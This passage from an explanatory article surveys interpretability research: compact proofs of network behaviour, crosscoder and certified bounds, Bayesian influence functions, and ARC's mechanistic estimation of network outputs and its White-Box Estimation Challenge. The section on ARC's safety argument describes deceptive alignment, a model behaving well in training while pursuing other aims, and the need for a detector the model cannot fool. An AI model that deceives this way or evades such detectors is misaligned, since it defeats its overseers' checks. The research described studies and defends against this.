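Filan, Wu's research manager during the project, asked what people would learn from more papers on toy problems, since he wasn't worried about networks multiplying group elements. Much of the work had seemed to him to be tedious matrix calculations. Gross replied that the tedious calculations carry over to other networks. The methods for bounding errors in the max-of-K study had worked unchanged on the group and modular addition networks, and he expected them to work wherever a network multiplies matrices. He also hoped to find a looser kind of symmetry in language models. If a model treats two synonyms alike, one step of a proof could cover both. He did not yet have results from a language model to support this idea.

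Noise is a more serious obstacle. The group networks have one hidden layer, so the verifier makes its pessimistic estimate only once. In a deeper network, the worst-case error from each layer feeds into the next. Gross told Filan that fine-tuning might remove noise that serves no purpose, and that he was advising projects to try it. Other noise is a side effect of circuits that do useful work elsewhere, so training can't just suppress it. He suggested handling this noise by arranging the network's internal directions systematically instead of at random, so that a short calculation could put an upper bound on their overlap.

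He did not expect compact proofs for large models, as companies now deploy them, to do more than merge a few nearly identical cases. He saw no fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to alter a model to make such proofs possible, and he thought this might be worth the considerable cost where the stakes are extremely high.

Filan pointed out that even a proof of average accuracy wouldn't rule out a rare catastrophe. Gross answered that these proofs already divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst outcome in each. A researcher can therefore give dangerous cases more weight without changing the method, though the bound might become much worse. Gross also suggested proving that a second model would judge the first one's outputs safe. He argued that the second model wouldn't have to be very trustworthy, because a short enough proof would show why the outputs pass, and people could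 check whether the reason was good. This would require short proofs about large models, which do not yet exist.

### Assessments and later work

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used criteria from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with three other interpretability methods. They judged compact proofs promising because the method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity, and a useful bound generally requires a causal account of the mechanism. They also called scaling the method to much larger models an open problem. Their assessment is not fully independent, because Jaburi co-wrote the group paper. The article also lists a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation, which Gross had described as a remedy for noise.

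Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a different measure in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They agree that researchers can't objectively verify or compare explanations without a formal framework. Their framework also scores an explanation on faithfulness and complexity, but it draws on minimum description length, which favours explanations that take less information to write down. Compact proofs instead measure the work needed to check a claim about the network's behaviour. The two measures can rank explanations differently because, as Gross told Filan, a larger description of a network can still shorten the computation if only a small part of it is active on each input.

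Gross's main project at the time of the interview aimed to remove another bottleneck, the need to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), on which he is a corresponding author, reports the outcome. A crosscoder is a separately trained network that describes a model's activations at many layers using one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A general recipe for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model that has one. The error in such a proof grows from layer to layer according to

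ε(l) ≤ K(l) · ε(l − 1) + t(l)

where ε(l) is the possible error after layer l, K(l) is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, and t(l) is the new error it adds. If K were 2 throughout, ten layers would multiply an initial error by 1,024. In practice the recipe gives non-vacuous bounds for a single multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, the part of a transformer that contains the ReLU-like units, but not for an entire model.

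The new error t(l) arises partly because several features act on the same unit at once, and its size shows where this happens. The researchers used this to train crosscoders in which one feature dominates each unit. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, they raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in accuracy of description. In the middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The proof technique is therefore already usable as a diagnostic for language models, though it has not yet produced a useful guarantee about one.

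Guarantees exist for narrower claims about language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study the simplified networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model to read off its features. They compute a certified limit on how far a substitute's output can depart from the original's when the input varies within a small region, such as one containing synonyms of the words in a sentence. Retraining one substitute to suit the verifier lowered this limit by about 90% in a layer of GPT-2. This retraining changes only the explanation, whereas Gross proposed retraining the model itself.

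The limits were much looser in GPT-2's later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors there, so the looseness does not come only from the verifier overestimating the errors. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives similar guarantees for attention, for example that the tokens that a part of the model attends to most stay the same under small changes to the input. Both methods cover only inputs close to a chosen one, and Ladner and Althoff's works one layer at a time. The bounds for the group networks cover the whole network and all 14,400 pairs.

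## Two later methods: tracing training data and estimating outputs without sampling

A researcher who writes a compact proof has to assume the worst about every error the explanation doesn't cover, which usually leaves no useful bound for a deep network. Wu's two later papers give up guarantees about individual networks and produce estimates instead. The researchers checked these estimates against the results of much slower procedures, retraining networks many times in one paper and running networks on billions of inputs in the other.

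### Classical influence functions

When a model behaves oddly, its developers may want to know which training examples are responsible. They could delete one example, retrain the model and compare the results, but repeating this for every example would take far too much computation. An influence function estimates how the model's behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training.

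Write ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on training example i when the weights are w, and w* for the trained weights, which minimise the total loss. Let φ be the quantity of interest, usually the loss on some other example. The classical formula is

IF(i, φ) = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w*)

∇ is the gradient, the list of first derivatives with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Giving example i more weight in the loss moves the minimum away from w*. The product H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ gives the size and direction of this shift, which is small along directions where the loss curves steeply and large along directions where it is nearly flat. Multiplying the shift by ∇φ gives the change in φ.

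If the loss is completely flat in some direction, H has no inverse and the formula is undefined. Neural networks have many flat directions. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the network's output. The usual remedy, called damping, is to add a small constant γ to the diagonal of H. Size is another obstacle, since the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries. EK-FAC, the leading Hessian-based method, approximates H one layer at a time and builds each layer's block from two much smaller matrices. It handles only linear and convolutional layers, and some of its error remains no matter how much data it uses.

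### Replacing the Hessian with a covariance

Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by looking at many weight settings near w* instead of at w* alone. They define a probability distribution that favours settings with a low training loss and settings close to the trained ones:

p(w) ∝ exp(−Σₖ ℓₖ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) of example i on the loss for example j is then

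BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ(w), ℓⱼ(w))

If settings that do badly on i also tend to do badly on j, the covariance is positive and the BIF is negative. Giving i more weight would favour settings that do well on i, and these also tend to do well on j, so the average loss on j would fall. The BIF is the exact rate at which the average of ℓⱼ over the distribution changes as i gains weight. Flat directions don't cause problems, because the distribution spreads out along them until the γ term limits the spread.

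The two measures can be compared on a model with a single weight, w. The training data are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the loss on a data point z is (w − z)²/2. The trained weight is the average, 1, and the second derivative of the total loss is 4. At w = 1, the gradient of the loss is −3 for the point 4 and 1 for the point 0, so the classical influence of the point 4 on the loss at 0 is −1 × ¼ × (−3) = 0.75. The influence is positive because counting the 4 more heavily in training moves w up, away from 0, which raises the loss at 0.

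With a flat prior (γ = 0), the BIF's distribution over w is normal, with mean 1 and variance ¼, and the negative covariance is 0.75 − 1/32, or about 0.719. The 1/32 correction arises because extra weight on any point also narrows the distribution, which slightly lowers the average loss. This correction shrinks faster than the main term as the dataset grows. Kreer and colleagues show that the classical influence is the leading term of the BIF whenever the Hessian can be inverted, and that the damped version is the leading term when γ is above zero.

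Both figures are rates of change for a tiny adjustment. Deleting the 4 altogether would move w to 0 and lower the loss at 0 by 0.5, less than one would estimate from either figure.

### Sampling nearby weights

For a real network there is no formula for the covariance, so Kreer and colleagues estimate it by letting the weights wander around w*. Each step is

w ← w − (ε/2) · [(nβ/m) Σₖ ∇ℓₖ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

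The sum covers a random batch of m of the n training examples, ε sets the step size, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε. The gradient pulls the weights towards low loss, the γ term pulls them back towards their trained values, and the noise keeps them moving. β controls how strongly the training data counts. At each step, the program records the losses on all the examples of interest, then uses these records to compute the covariances.

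The procedure works for any differentiable network and can compare individual tokens as well as whole passages. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, the losses on "She" and the French "elle" rose and fell together, as did those on "3" and "three".

### Tests against EK-FAC

The main accuracy test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and an image classifier with about two million weights. The researchers retrained the classifier 100 times on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they added up the influences of its examples to predict the retrained model's losses, then measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. The BIF and EK-FAC scored about the same. The BIF did slightly better with less data and EK-FAC with more, although the second difference was within the margin of error. EK-FAC was around five times faster.

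The scores varied considerably when Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with new random seeds, even though the two methods agreed within each repeat. They conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the real effect of individual examples. Either problem makes matching EK-FAC a limited achievement.

On the largest Pythia language models, however, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at measuring the influence of 400 training passages on 18 queries. EK-FAC spends most of its time preparing an approximation of the Hessian, which it can store and reuse, so its disadvantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. The test compared only the computing resources each method used, because retraining models of this size was too expensive. When the researchers inspected the passages that each method ranked highest for one query,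 neither selection made obvious sense.

They did retrain a small language model, Pythia-14M, by fine-tuning it on random halves of a set of Wikipedia passages. The BIF scored 0.110 with the best settings from a wide search, while EK-FAC scored 0.221. Even GradSim, which multiplies the two gradients and ignores curvature, scored 0.198. This poor result is the only measurement of the BIF's accuracy on a language model, and its large speed advantage is on models where nobody has measured its accuracy.

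Kreer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the sampling. The usual guarantees that the noisy steps explore the whole distribution may fail for neural networks, and there is no established way to choose β and γ. These settings also affect what the BIF measures, because they help define the distribution. In the published experiments, γ ranged from 300 to 50,000. The choice of settings may explain some odd disagreements between the BIF and EK-FAC. For example, pictures of oranges help a classifier recognise a lemon according to the BIF, but hurt it according to EK-FAC. The measured influence could reflect that both are fruit at a coarse setting, and that they are different fruits at a fine one. The researchers expect better sampling to close the gap with EK-FAC, but they have not yet shown that it does.

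Wu ran the initial retraining experiments and helped with the early implementation, the search for settings and the writing. Jesse Hoogland conceived and led the project, and Philipp Kreer led the experiments.

### Estimating an average from the weights

Wu had a larger part in ARC's May 2026 paper, as a joint first author. The paper is about finding the average output of a given multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying an activation function such as the ReLU. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the average is over random inputs. The standard method is to run the network on many of these inputs and take the mean. Wu and colleagues instead calculate the average from the weights, without running the network on any input.

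This is easy for a single unit in the first layer. The unit takes a weighted sum of n independent Gaussian inputs, each with variance 1, and its weights are random with variance 2/n, so the sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance close to 2. A Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average of σ/√(2π) after a ReLU. For a variance of exactly 2, this is 1.414/2.507 = 0.564.

Each unit in the second layer takes a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs. Its mean is the same weighted sum of their means, but its variance also depends on how those outputs vary together, since they all come from the same inputs. The method therefore tracks the covariance of every pair of units. Multiplying by a weight matrix W turns a covariance matrix Σ into exactly WΣWᵀ. For two different units, the ReLU multiplies their covariance by approximately the product of the two units' probabilities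 of having a positive input. If both inputs have mean 0 and their covariance is 0.1, the covariance of the outputs is about 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. The method then treats the second layer's inputs as Gaussian and repeats these steps.

In a wide network, these inputs are nearly Gaussian because each is a sum of many small terms. The remaining difference shows up in their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the covariances, and the third-order ones measure lopsidedness and three-way dependence. For a Gaussian, all cumulants from third order upwards are zero. Cumulant propagation carries the cumulants up to a chosen order K from layer to layer and drops nearly all the rest. The mean squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

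ARC proposed cumulant propagation in 2022, and the new paper adds details that make it accurate. Most cumulants shrink as the network gets wider, but some that include the same unit more than once, such as a unit's variance, do not. The algorithm has to treat these separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this treatment and a related correction, the error stopped falling with width.

### Speed and accuracy

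Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Each run takes about n² operations, so the total is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their fastest algorithm needs on the order of n/ε² operations.

The theorem bounds the average error over random networks, with the number of layers fixed as the width grows. It requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². At width 256, sampling would need about 65,000 runs to reach that accuracy. The theorem also requires the activation function to be a polynomial, which the ReLU is not. Wu and his co-authors believe they can remove the polynomial condition, and their experiments with ReLU networks showed the predicted improvement with width.

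The researchers estimated the true averages from 17 billion samples per network. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4, because its errors build up from layer to layer, while sampling error doesn't depend on depth. In running time, the algorithm was still better than sampling with two hidden layers but did worse in general, which the researchers attribute largely to unoptimised code.

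### Rare events and training

Sampling is least accurate when the event of interest is rare. If an event happens once in a million inputs, a few thousand samples will almost certainly miss it. To test this case, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a function that equals 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. Its relative error was below 30% even for probabilities of roughly one in 570,000, which is 100 times smaller than one in 5,695. At that level, always guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. The algorithm was more accurate than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly another 100 times smaller. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

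The paper credits earlier work on this problem to "Wu and Hilton". That Wu is Gabriel Wu, a former ARC intern, and not Wilson.

Because the estimates are differentiable, they can also replace sampled losses in training. Wu and his co-authors trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, once with estimated losses and once with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Training on the estimates worked but was slightly less efficient than stochastic gradient descent. One likely reason is that the smaller network stops being random as it learns. Another is that the estimates err in a consistent direction, so their errors can add up over many steps, while random sampling errors tend to cancel.

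### ARC's safety argument

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate a model's outputs without sampling so that it can find and prevent behaviour too rare to show up in testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), which Wu co-wrote, starts from a simple training scheme. Developers build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that make catastrophe likely, and train the model to make catastrophe unlikely. Each step requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and sampling is far too slow if that probability is tiny.

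Knowing how the system works could reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring it directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities and multiply them. The example assumes that someone already knows the conditions are independent, and discovering such facts about a real model is most of the difficulty.

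*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies this to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. ARC argues that good estimates for the most advanced models should expose the deception, even if the model looks harmless on every training input. Training on the estimates could then remove the dangerous behaviour before it occurs. This also requires a detector that the model can't fool, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

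### The matching sampling principle

ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network there is an estimator at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. The estimator takes the network's weights and an explanation of them, which can be at most about as long as the list of weights. The estimator must do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

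The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce the average from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose the known structure suggests an average of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 sampled inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for only those 100 inputs and still estimate an average of 0 for the rest, unless its explanation included a reason for the pattern.

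The principle rests on the intuition that a deviation too large to be chance must have a cause in the network's structure, so a full explanation would include it. This intuition is not a proof. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture "bold", since it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

The explanations differ from those in compact proofs in that they are meant for an algorithm, and people may not be able to understand them. Unlike the verifier for the group networks, ARC's estimator doesn't have to check its explanation. ARC argues that a second algorithm could build the explanation alongside training, and that accuracy on average over training runs would be a sufficient guarantee. Some facts may have no short proof, such as the fact that training picked an unusually unlucky set of weights.

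### From random to trained networks

The main limit of the 2026 algorithm is that it is built for random weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm drops these. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, where the inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The inputs are another obstacle, because the algorithm starts from a distribution with a known formula, and there is no such formula for the text that people give to a language model.

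In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that even for random networks, its methods "break down as the depth grows", and invited others to improve them. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, lists Wu among the organisers. Entrants write a program that estimates the average outputs of random ReLU networks of width 256 within a fixed budget of operations, and they may use any method, including sampling.

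The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers, and the next round, Phase 1, used networks with 32. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that improved forms of sampling beat cumulant propagation at this depth. The gain from ARC's third-order algorithm fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32, where the algorithm was unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. This fits the theory, which predicts an advantage only when the network is wide enough for its depth.

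Calculation from the weights was still useful as an aid to sampling. Among the entries with published methods, the one with the lowest error used a quick Gaussian approximation to sort units into almost always off, almost always on and varying, and concentrated its samples on the varying units. The leading entries had errors roughly 100 times smaller, but their creators had not published their methods. These errors were so close to the noise in the organisers' reference values that it was unclear whether the leading entries would do as well on new networks.

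Those scores were provisional because, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the organisers were still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries when the final round opened. Submissions for that round closed on 17 October 2026. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) describe a separate prize for algorithmic ideas that favours mechanistic methods over heavily tuned sampling, so the contest may advance ARC's approach even if a sampling method scores highest.
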